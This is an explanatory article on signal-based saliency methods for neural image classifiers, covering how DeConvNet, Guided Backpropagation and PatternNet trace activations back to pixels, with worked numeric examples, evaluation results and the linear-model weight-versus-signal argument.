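# Signal-based saliency methods and input invariance: DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet

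## Saliency maps and the three things they can show

A saliency map is an array of numbers, the same size as an input image, that marks which parts of the image matter to a chosen output of a neural network. The output may be the score for a class such as "cat", or the activation of a single neuron inside the network. Researchers usually display the map as a picture, with bright pixels where the numbers are large. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several other names for it, including sensitivity map, pixel attribution map and feature relevance.

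Signal methods are one family of techniques for making these maps. They start from an activated neuron and send a signal backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels, to show which pattern in the image caused the activation. The main ones are DeConvNet (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), Guided Backpropagation (Springenberg et al., 2014) and PatternNet (2017). DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation produce very sharp pictures, and much of the literature on them is a debate over whether the sharpness comes from the network or from the photograph.

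### The parts of an image classifier

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The classifier turns the list into one score per class. It works in layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, its bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

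In most of the networks relevant here, the result then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), h = max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without a step like this between layers, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the scores fit a large set of labelled images. A saliency method examines the trained network without changing it.

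In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer uses fewer weights because each neuron receives only a small patch of the input, and neurons at every position share the same weights, called a filter. Sliding a filter across the image produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with large values wherever the weighted sum of the patch is large. Max-pooling layers then shrink the grid by dividing it into small windows and keeping only the largest value in each, so a slight shift of the object makes little difference to later layers.

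In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network typical of the period for their experiments. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by fully connected layers. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each class in the ImageNet recognition challenge. They trained the network on 1.2 million photographs.

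Those last outputs are the class scores. The softmax then converts them into probabilities, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(S_k), but saliency methods usually explain the score S_c instead. Simonyan and colleagues gave the reason when describing a companion technique, which searches for an artificial image that maximizes a class's score. The probability of a class can also rise because the scores of the other classes fall, and the resulting image then no longer represents the class. They also tried the search with probabilities, and the images were worse.

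### Backpropagation and the gradient map

A forward pass runs the image through the layers in order and produces the scores. Backpropagation goes through them in reverse and computes the derivative of one chosen score with respect to every quantity in the network, including the pixels. It is best known as the algorithm used in training, which needs the derivatives with respect to the weights. Computing a saliency map leaves the weights fixed and uses only the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

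The calculation is the chain rule applied many times. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a sum over all the paths that connect a pixel to the score, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the nonlinearities it crosses. Each kind of layer has a simple backward step:

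- A convolution becomes another convolution, with the filter flipped.
- A ReLU has slope 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so an inactive neuron blocks every path through it. This on/off state is the ReLU's forward gate.
- Max-pooling sends the whole derivative to the position that held the maximum, and the record of that position is the max-pooling switch.

A small example network has two input pixels, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 1, so its ReLU outputs h₁ = 1. The second computes −x₁ + 2x₂ = −1, so its ReLU outputs h₂ = 0. The score is S = 2h₁ + 5h₂ = 2. Because the second neuron is inactive, it contributes nothing to the gradient, despite its weight of 5. The first neuron contributes 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2 × (−1) = −2 for x₂. The gradient is therefore (2, −2), which means that a small increase in x₁ raises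 the score by twice that amount, and the same increase in x₂ lowers it equally.

Near a given photograph, a linear function approximates the network's score for class c, S_c(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w is the vector of the score's derivatives with respect to the input, evaluated at that photograph. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three channels for colour images. Computing the map takes a single backward pass. Large values mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most.

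Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects. They took the brightest and darkest parts of each map as seeds for a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge this gave an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, although their network had learned from class labels alone and the winner had also trained on object positions. Gradient maps therefore carry information about where the object is, though the colour segmentation also contributed to this result. Ancona and colleagues point out that taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class.

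### Function, signal and attribution

The meaning of a bright pixel in a saliency map depends on the method that produced the map. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three things a map can show, starting from how a single neuron processes its input. The signal, s, is the part of the input that carries the information the neuron extracts. The rest is the distractor, d, which carries no information about the neuron's output, and training sets the weights to cancel it. For example, if a neuron responds to an edge in a small patch of a photograph, the contrast across the edge is signal. The overall brightness of the patch, which changes with the weather, is a distractor, and weights that sum to zero will cancel it.

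In symbols, and leaving biases aside, x = s + d, with wᵀs = y and wᵀd = 0, where y is the neuron's output before any ReLU. The weight vector w is the filter, since it extracts y from the data. The direction in the data along which y varies is the pattern, a, and the signal is the pattern scaled by the output, s = ay. A saliency map can then show one of three things:

- The function: how would the output change if a given pixel changed slightly? The gradient map shows this, and for a linear neuron it is simply w.
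- The signal: which part of the input produced the activation? For a linear neuron the right answer is ay. DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet aim at this.
- The attribution: how much of the output does each pixel account for? For a linear neuron the best answer is w ⊙ s, the filter and the signal multiplied element by element.

An example from Ancona and colleagues shows the difference between the function and the attribution. Suppose a linear model predicts a saver's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the second investment looks nearly ten times as important. But a saver who puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second will get 1,050 from the first and 100 from the second, so by attribution the first matters more. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient compares the effect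 of each unit invested, while the attribution compares how much each investment contributes to the total. Finding the signal requires data as well as the formula, because it depends on how the two sums vary together with C among savers.

Signal methods take their aim from Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to show "what input pattern originally caused a given activation in the feature maps" (quoted in Kindermans et al.). DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation use the same backward pass as the gradient map except at the ReLUs, while PatternNet replaces the filters with patterns learned from data. Each method produces a superposition of the directions it assumes for the neurons along the backward pass, not a reconstruction of the image.

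A second 2017 paper, *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues), keeps the division and distinguishes attribution methods by completeness, meaning that the contributions of all the pixels should add up, at least approximately, to the output. But *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) and many later papers define "attribution method" broadly enough to include saliency methods in general, so a claim about "attribution methods" may or may not include DeConvNet.

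### The attribution methods in formulas

Four attribution methods often appear in comparisons with signal maps. Below, Rᵢ is the value for pixel i, and r is the quantity that a neuron passes down to its inputs.

- Gradient times Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value: Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.
- Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline image x′, often all zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two: Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.
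- Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer, in proportion to their share in each weighted sum: rᵢ = (wᵢxᵢ / z) · r, where z includes the bias. An input that feeds several neurons collects a share from each. The variant known as ε-LRP adds a tiny number to z to avoid division by zero.
- Deep Taylor Decomposition measures each input from a root point x₀, a reference input for which wᵀx₀ = 0: rᵢ = (wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) / wᵀx) · r. Here the bias counts as the weight of an extra, constant input.

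With x₀ = 0, Deep Taylor Decomposition becomes the LRP rule above. Kindermans and colleagues point out that choosing a root point means estimating the distractor, so a root point of zero assumes that the whole image is signal. Their PatternAttribution method, the companion of PatternNet, instead sets x₀ = x − a(wᵀx), where the pattern a is learned from data, which gives the rule rᵢ = wᵢaᵢ · r.

In the two-pixel network, Gradient times Input gives (6, −2), which adds up to 4, while the score is 2. LRP also gives (6, −2), and its formula assigns the remaining −2 to the first hidden neuron's bias of −1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (3, −1), because that neuron is inactive along the first half of the line from baseline to image, so the average gradient is only (1, −1). These values add up to 2, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Completeness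 therefore separates attribution methods from other methods less cleanly than the 2017 definition suggests, since Kindermans and colleagues count Gradient times Input as an attribution method even though its values need not add up to any particular quantity.

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP and Gradient times Input coincide in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, which is why the two methods agree in the example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states this result only for networks without biases. The example has a bias, but the methods still agree because the LRP rule puts the bias in the denominator.

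Sarpong and Commey also illustrate why one might want more than the gradient, using the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output there is about 0.993 higher than at x = 0, but the slope is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. A gradient map would give this input almost no importance, while Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 increase to it.

### Where signal methods stand now, and what is in dispute

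The survey by Sarpong and Commey sorts today's methods into four families. Shapley methods divide the score among the inputs as cooperative game theory divides a payoff among players. Path methods, of which Integrated Gradients is the standard case, accumulate gradients between a baseline and the input. Perturbation methods alter parts of the input and record how the score changes. The fourth family, gradient and backpropagation methods, includes the gradient map, Gradient times Input, LRP, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. The survey has no separate class for signal methods and does not include PatternNet. Its literature search ran to the end of 2024, with one later addition, so it reflects the settled field more than the newest work. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a coarser scheme that also gives signal methods no class of their own.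 It groups Guided Backpropagation and LRP as gradient-based methods, in contrast to perturbation-based ones. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) presents DeConvNet as an early approach that came before these two families.

Sarpong and Commey describe DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation as first derivatives with a modified rule. Neither method satisfies completeness, which requires a map's values to add up to the output score, or implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same map. Lacking completeness matters little for a signal method, because a picture of what a neuron detected need not add up to a score, and Zeiler and Fergus never presented theirs as a set of contributions. But the newer classifications drop the signal as a category, and with it the standard for judging these maps, which is whether they show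 the signal.

The literature often confuses two questions about signal maps. The first is whether a map shows what a neuron detected. Kindermans and colleagues doubted that DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps do, because both methods work with the filters, and a filter has to cancel the distractor as well as pick up the signal. The second, more basic question is whether the map depends on the model at all. A map that doesn't depend on the model can show what the neuron detected only by luck, but a map may depend on the model and still show the wrong thing.

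The evidence on this second question seems mixed. Kindermans and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet satisfy input invariance, which requires a saliency method to respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. But Sarpong and Commey list Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet as failing the randomisation test, which compares the map of a trained network with the map of one whose weights are random. Molnar's chapter likens methods that fail such tests to edge detectors, which trace outlines in any picture and need no training. Researchers still make this comparison. *Feature salience* (2026) ran DeConvNet and four other model-dependent methods alongside a Laplace filter, a classical edge detector that has no access to the model.

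## How DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation trace an activation back to the pixels

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to explain why convolutional networks classified photographs so well. They argued that without this knowledge, designing a better network came down to trial and error. First-layer filters are easy to inspect because their weights apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as a picture. The weights of a fourth-layer filter apply to the outputs of the third layer, so a viewer can learn almost nothing from a picture of them. Zeiler and Fergus therefore traced single activations in the later layers back to the pixels to see what in the photograph had caused them.

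DeConvNet adapts deconvolutional networks, which were proposed in 2011 for learning features without labels, to visualisation. It reuses the filters of an already trained network and learns nothing itself.

### The backward pass of DeConvNet

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass of the photograph, during which the program records the switch of every max-pooling window. The backward pass then goes as follows:

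1. Choose one neuron, keep its activation, and set all the other activations in its layer to zero.
2. Unpool: put each value back at the position that the switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
3. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
4. Filter: send the values through the transposed filters to the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

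Suppose a max-pooling window holds the activations 1, 5, 0 and 2. The forward pass outputs 5, and the switch records that it came from the second position. If a value of 3 later comes back to this window, unpooling puts 3 in the second position and 0 in the other three.

Zeiler and Fergus justified the rectification by arguing that reconstructed feature maps should be non-negative, like the forward-pass maps that a ReLU produces. Their argument is based on how a reconstructed layer should look, but the rectification departs from the chain rule.

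The transposed filters multiply a neuron's value r by its filter w and add the result, r·w, to the neuron's patch of the layer below, so contributions sum where patches overlap. For a convolution, this means sliding the flipped filter over the grid. Transposing a filter does not invert it, so this step only roughly reconstructs the layer below. The network in the paper also normalises contrast between some of its layers, and the backward pass does not undo this.

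Zeiler and Fergus applied DeConvNet to the nine strongest activations of each feature map across ImageNet's validation photographs. They found corners and edges in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in layer 5. The nine photographs for one layer-5 feature map seemed to have little in common, but the DeConvNet pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. The pictures also showed artefacts in layer 2 of AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Zeiler and Fergus removed the artefacts and improved accuracy by shrinking the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and moving them two pixels at a time instead of four.

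To test DeConvNet, they slid a grey square over three test photographs and recorded the activity of one feature map. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the DeConvNet picture, and they took this as validation of the method. The result is better evidence for the picture's location than for its content, because covering that region would have lowered the activity whatever pattern DeConvNet had drawn there.

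### Only the ReLU step differs from the gradient

About a month later, Simonyan and colleagues compared DeConvNet with ordinary backpropagation, one layer type at a time, and showed how close the two are. Let f be the activation under study, Xₙ the input to layer n, and Rₙ the reconstruction of Xₙ that DeConvNet computes.

- Convolution with a filter K: the gradient is ∂f/∂Xₙ = ∂f/∂Xₙ₊₁ ⋆ K̂, where K̂ is the flipped filter and ⋆ stands for convolution. DeConvNet computes Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ ⋆ K̂, which is the same operation.
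- Max-pooling: the switch sends DeConvNet's value to the same position as the gradient.
- ReLU: backpropagation applies the forward gate, which is open where Xₙ > 0. DeConvNet instead lets its value through where Rₙ₊₁ > 0.

At a ReLU, whether backpropagation passes a value back depends on the sign of the ReLU's input in the forward pass, whereas in DeConvNet it depends on the sign of the value being passed back. The only other difference is the starting value. Backpropagation starts from 1, while DeConvNet starts from the neuron's own activation, say 7. Doubling the input to any step doubles its output, so starting from 7 instead of 1 only makes the whole map seven times larger, and this difference disappears when the values are scaled for display.

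Simonyan and colleagues concluded that the backward pass can start from a neuron in any layer. Zeiler and Fergus had visualised convolutional layers, but the same method works from a class score at the top of the fully connected layers, and most later papers use it that way.

### Why Springenberg and colleagues changed the rule

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built networks without max-pooling. Instead, some convolutional layers move their filters two positions at a time, which shrinks the grid much as pooling does. On ImageNet, one such network's first guess was wrong for 41.2 per cent of photographs, compared with 40.7 per cent for AlexNet, which has about six times as many parameters.

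A network without pooling has no switches, so DeConvNet can run on it without an input image. This gave clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues explained that a neuron in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, while a neuron in a high layer responds to many different images that no single picture can represent. One can still find what activated a high-layer neuron in a particular image, but DeConvNet cannot do this without switches because it has no information about the image.

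The forward gates do have that information, so Springenberg and colleagues combined the two conditions. A value passes down through a ReLU only if the neuron was active in the forward pass and the value itself is positive. They called the method Guided Backpropagation because the signal from the higher layers guides the usual backward pass. They blocked negative values because these belong to neurons that lower the activation under study, and the picture should show what raised it.

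"Striving for Simplicity" compared the methods by replacing the larger filter steps with 2×2 max-pooling after training, which gave DeConvNet its switches. Guided Backpropagation produced equally clear pictures with and without switches, while DeConvNet failed completely without them. The paper acknowledged that adding the pooling only after training might have handicapped DeConvNet, so it repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, where Guided Backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. It judged the pictures by eye, on a small number of photographs. The comparisons are good evidence that Guided Backpropagation doesn't need switches, but weak evidence that its pictures are closer to what the neurons detected.

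### The three rules in numbers

Let z be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, and R the value that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. Write 1[…] for a factor that is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The ReLU then passes down:

- gradient: 1[z > 0] · R
- DeConvNet: 1[R > 0] · R
- Guided Backpropagation: 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

Four neurons cover all the possible combinations of signs:

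| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input z | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Backward value R | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Gradient passes | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| DeConvNet passes | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation passes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 was inactive, so it contributed nothing to the activation under study, yet DeConvNet sends the largest value in the row through it. This is a defect in a method meant to show what caused an activation, and the forward gate removes it. Neuron 3 was active and lowered the activation. The gradient keeps the −1, while DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard it.

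Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, call the step that discards negative values the backward ReLU, and argue that it makes both DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation recover the input image instead of explaining the network's decision. DeConvNet used this step before Guided Backpropagation did, although the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) presents Guided Backpropagation as a way to stop the negative gradients "found in the deconvolution approach". Guided Backpropagation adds the backward ReLU to the gradient, or equivalently adds the forward gate to DeConvNet.

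### A small network worked in full

An example network has two input pixels, three hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The input is (2, 1). The hidden filters are (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the output weights are 4, −1 and 1.

In the forward pass, the hidden neurons compute 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and −2 + 1 = −1. The ReLUs turn these values into 1, 3 and 0, so the network's output is 4·1 − 1·3 + 1·0 = 1. Because the output is 1, starting the backward pass from 1 or from the activation gives the same result.

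Going backwards, the output weights deliver the values 4, −1 and 1 to the three hidden neurons. Each rule then lets some of them through, and the filters carry what remains to the pixels:

| | Passes the ReLUs | Sum of the filters | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, −1, 0) | 4·(1, −1) − 1·(1, 1) | (3, −5) |
| DeConvNet | (4, 0, 1) | 4·(1, −1) + 1·(−1, 1) | (3, −3) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (4, 0, 0) | 4·(1, −1) | (4, −4) |

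Only the gradient predicts how the output changes. Raising the first pixel from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.3, as the gradient of 3 implies, whereas Guided Backpropagation would imply 0.4. The difference arises because Guided Backpropagation leaves out the second hidden neuron, which has the largest activation of the three and lowers the output by 3. Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither their method nor DeConvNet computes a true gradient.

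The Guided Backpropagation map still contains a negative number because the backward ReLU acts at the hidden neurons, and there is no ReLU between the first filters and the pixels. The −1 in the first filter therefore gives −4 at the second pixel. A display that shows only positive values would mark the first pixel and leave the second dark.

According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out in such a display only if some path leads from it to the chosen neuron through active ReLUs, with a positive derivative at every step. The paper concludes that the map shows evidence for the presence of features and contains many more zeros than a gradient map. Such a path does not guarantee that the pixel stands out, because the backward pass adds up the contributions of all paths that meet at a neuron before applying the backward ReLU,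 so a strong negative contribution can cancel a positive one.

### What the input contributes to the map

Swapping the two pixels makes the input (1, 2). The hidden neurons now compute −1, 3 and 1, so the first becomes inactive and the third active. Starting each backward pass from 1, the gradient becomes (−2, 0) and Guided Backpropagation gives (−1, 1). DeConvNet still gives (3, −3), even though most of that map comes from the first neuron, which is now inactive.

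The same holds for every input and for any network without pooling. DeConvNet's backward pass uses the output weights, the filters and the signs of the backward values, none of which depend on the photograph. If the pass starts from the neuron's own activation, the photograph changes only the scale of the map. This is why Springenberg and colleagues could run DeConvNet without a photograph.

With max-pooling, the DeConvNet map depends on the photograph through the switches. For example, suppose a single filter (1, −1) slides over three pixels, so that one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₃, and the output is the larger of the two. For the input (3, 1, 0), the neurons compute 2 and 1, the switch points to the first, and the map is (1, −1, 0). For (3, 2, 0), they compute 1 and 2, the switch points to the second, and the map is (0, 1, −1). Both maps contain the same filter, and the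 input determines only its position. In a deep network with thousands of switches, many small filters placed this way can follow the outlines of an object quite closely.

An earlier experiment fits this account. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus compared DeConvNet pictures made with different kinds of pooling. The pictures showed many of the input image's edges with max-pooling, but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which keeps no record of a winning position.

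Nie and colleagues explain that the switches can stand in for forward gates because they nearly always select an active neuron. Pooling picks the largest activation in each window, and any positive activation is larger than zero. Sending the backward value only to the selected neuron therefore keeps it away from most inactive neurons, so DeConvNet with pooling behaves much like Guided Backpropagation. The match is imperfect, because a window in which every neuron was inactive still receives a value, and an active neuron receives none if another in its window was more active. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches may cause the texture-like patterns typical of DeConvNet pictures.

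A Guided Backpropagation map depends on the photograph only through the gates and any switches. In the two-pixel network, the inputs (2, 1), (4, 1) and (200, 100) all leave the first two hidden neurons active and the third inactive, so they all receive the map (4, −4), although the outputs are 1, 7 and 100. The same is true of the gradient in a network made only of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling. Gradient times Input also depends directly on the pixel values, because it multiplies the gradient by them.

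### Guided Grad-CAM

When a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, the Guided Backpropagation map for "cat" looks almost identical to the map for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Grad-CAM* by combining Guided Backpropagation with their own method, which distinguishes the two classes but produces only a blurry map.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map of that layer, with Z positions, and y the class score. Averaging the ordinary derivative over all the positions gives the feature map a weight, and the Grad-CAM map L is the positive part of the weighted sum:

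αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In VGG-16, a convolutional network that many of these papers use, L is a grid of only 14×14 values. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues got similar results using DeConvNet in place of Guided Backpropagation, but with artefacts and more noise.

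They tested the combination on 43 crowd workers, using photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object. The workers saw a map and had to name the kind it depicted. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation alone and 53.33 per cent with DeConvNet alone. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so neither signal method on its own helped much, if at all.

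The gain must come from the Grad-CAM factor. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, and they treat the stripes as important for predicting that kind of cat. But Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map for "boxer", the dog in the same photograph, as for "tiger cat", and Grad-CAM is too coarse to single out stripes. The product of the two maps is therefore evidence that the region of the cat mattered to the score, but not that the stripes mattered more than anything else in that region.

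Selvaraju and colleagues also masked patches of 2,510 photographs, ranked the patches by how much the score changed, and compared that ranking with each kind of map. The rank correlation was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation to get Guided Grad-CAM made the map sharper but hardly more faithful by this measure.

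One result supports Guided Backpropagation. In the same paper, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 with maps from the less accurate AlexNet, for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable by an average of 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps. The maps therefore differ enough between networks for untrained people to prefer the better one. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern for pictures of a wombat and a space shuttle. Across four networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, the Guided Backpropagation maps became more sharply focused as the error rate fell. This is hard to interpret because the networks also differ in depth and filter size, which would affect how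 a map looks regardless of what the network had learned.

### What the rules require of a network

Both methods need ReLUs, and DeConvNet also needs max-pooling for its map to depend on the photograph. The rest of the architecture can vary a good deal. ResNet-101, for example, has connections that skip layers, and the backward pass adds up the values that arrive by different routes.

Even for a ReLU network, the definition leaves some choices open. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried each method with the modified rule at every ReLU and with the modified rule only in the convolutional layers. A colour image also yields three values per pixel, and they tried ten ways to merge these into one. Two papers that report "Guided Backpropagation" may therefore show different maps for the same network and image. Other researchers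 re-invented Guided Backpropagation under the name DeSaliNet.

The result can also depend on how the network is coded. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, implements both methods by overriding the gradient wherever it finds a ReLU. According to its documentation, the ReLUs must be modules, separate components that the library can locate. If a ReLU is written as a plain function call instead, Captum doesn't override its gradient properly, and the result may be partly or wholly an ordinary gradient map. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, temporarily replaces components with "relu" in their names, so its output can depend on what the programmer named a layer.

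Many newer networks have no ReLUs. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) notes that many transformers, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa, use GELU instead. GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The curve resembles a smoothed ReLU, but it has no on/off state. Its slope is about 1.08 at z = 1 and about −0.08 at z = −1.

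GELU's small negative slopes make the rule ambiguous, because the result depends on whether one removes negative values before or after multiplying by the slope. With a ReLU, the order makes no difference. Neuron 4 in the table above has z = −1 and R = −4. Multiplying by the slope first gives about +0.33, which the backward ReLU keeps, while applying the backward ReLU first gives 0. For neuron 2, with z = −2 and R = 3, multiplying first gives 0 and applying the ReLU first gives about −0.26. One could also ignore the slope and gate by the sign of z. Springenberg and colleagues proposed their rule two years before GELU appeared, and no version of it for GELU seems to have become standard.

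Attention, the other main component of a transformer, computes weighted averages over positions, using weights that the network recalculates for each input. Part of the backward signal passes through the averaged values, much as it would through a filter, and part passes through the calculation of the weights. The original rules cover only the first path. Backpropagation still gives a correct derivative, but attention has no fixed filter whose pattern a picture could show.

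Some comparisons still include transformers. *The Weighting Game* (2022) uses Guided Backpropagation as a baseline for five Grad-CAM-type methods, and its models include two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and Swin-T. Both use GELUs, so software that modifies only ReLUs would return the plain gradient for them. Guided Grad-CAM also requires the chosen layer to line up spatially with the input, according to Captum's *Guided GradCAM* page. For the Grad-CAM half, *The Weighting Game* meets this requirement by rearranging the transformer's list of image patches into a grid. Methods designed for vision transformers tend to take a different approach. *LeGrad* (2025), for instance, differentiates the activation for a class with respect to the attention maps.

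### Who still uses them

Guided Backpropagation remained in use after *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reported that it fails randomisation tests. Captum and MONAI still offer it, and the research library SignXAI implements it alongside DeConvNet. Research papers often use the two methods as baselines for newer ones, and the 2026 comparison with a Laplace filter used DeConvNet in this way.

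Guided Backpropagation also works on inputs other than photographs. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied it to a system that answers questions about images, and traced each answer back to the words of the question as well as the pixels. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses it on a network that classifies heart recordings from people with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical pathway disturbs the heart's rhythm. Convolutional networks with ReLUs are still common in such work, so the rule applies without adaptation.

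The paper on heart recordings describes the map as measuring how relevant each part of the input is to the output score. That is an attribution, which Springenberg and colleagues did not claim to provide, and the two-pixel network shows how much a Guided Backpropagation map can differ from one. For the input (2, 1), Gradient times Input gives contributions of 6 and −5, which add up to the output of 1. Guided Backpropagation gives 4 and −4, which add up to 0, and would give the same values if the output were 100.

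## Why the weights of a linear model do not show the signal

DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation both pass values back through a network's filters, so the result can show the signal only if the filters look like the patterns that activate them. Brain imaging researchers had already found that a model's weights often do not look like these patterns, even when the model is linear. For example, an electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at dozens of electrodes on the scalp, and a linear classifier can learn to tell from them whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Many researchers assumed that the electrodes with large weights picked up the relevant brain activity.

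Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that the weights of a linear model do not reliably show where the signal is. A surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. The same weights are suitable for controlling a device by brain activity, where only the accuracy of the output matters. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, extended the argument to neural networks, where it became the basis of PatternNet a year later.

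### Two pixels and a distractor

The standard example has two pixels. Let y be the quantity that the model should recover, and e the strength of a distractor that is uncorrelated with y. The data are

x = a_s·y + a_d·e, with a_s = (1, 0) and a_d = (1, 1)

Pixel 1 is therefore y + e, and pixel 2 is just e. In the brain-imaging version, one electrode picks up the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. If y and e can each be 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases:

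| y | e | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Pixel 1 alone determines y in only two of the four cases. Pixel 2 alone gives no information about y. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 gives y in all four, so the best weights are w = (1, −1).

For y to come through at full strength, wᵀa_s must equal 1, which gives w₁ = 1. The second weight serves only to cancel the distractor, which requires wᵀa_d = w₁ + w₂ = 0 and hence w₂ = −1.

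Rotating the distractor makes this clearer. With a_d = (cos θ, sin θ), the same two conditions give w = (1, −cos θ / sin θ):

| Angle θ of the distractor | Signal direction | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | (1, 0) | (1, −1.73) |
| 45° | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 90° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 135° | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The signal is always in pixel 1, but the weight of pixel 2 can be negative, zero or positive, and can exceed the weight of pixel 1. As θ approaches zero, the weight of pixel 2 grows without limit in magnitude, because the distractor then points in almost the same direction as the signal and is very hard to separate from it.

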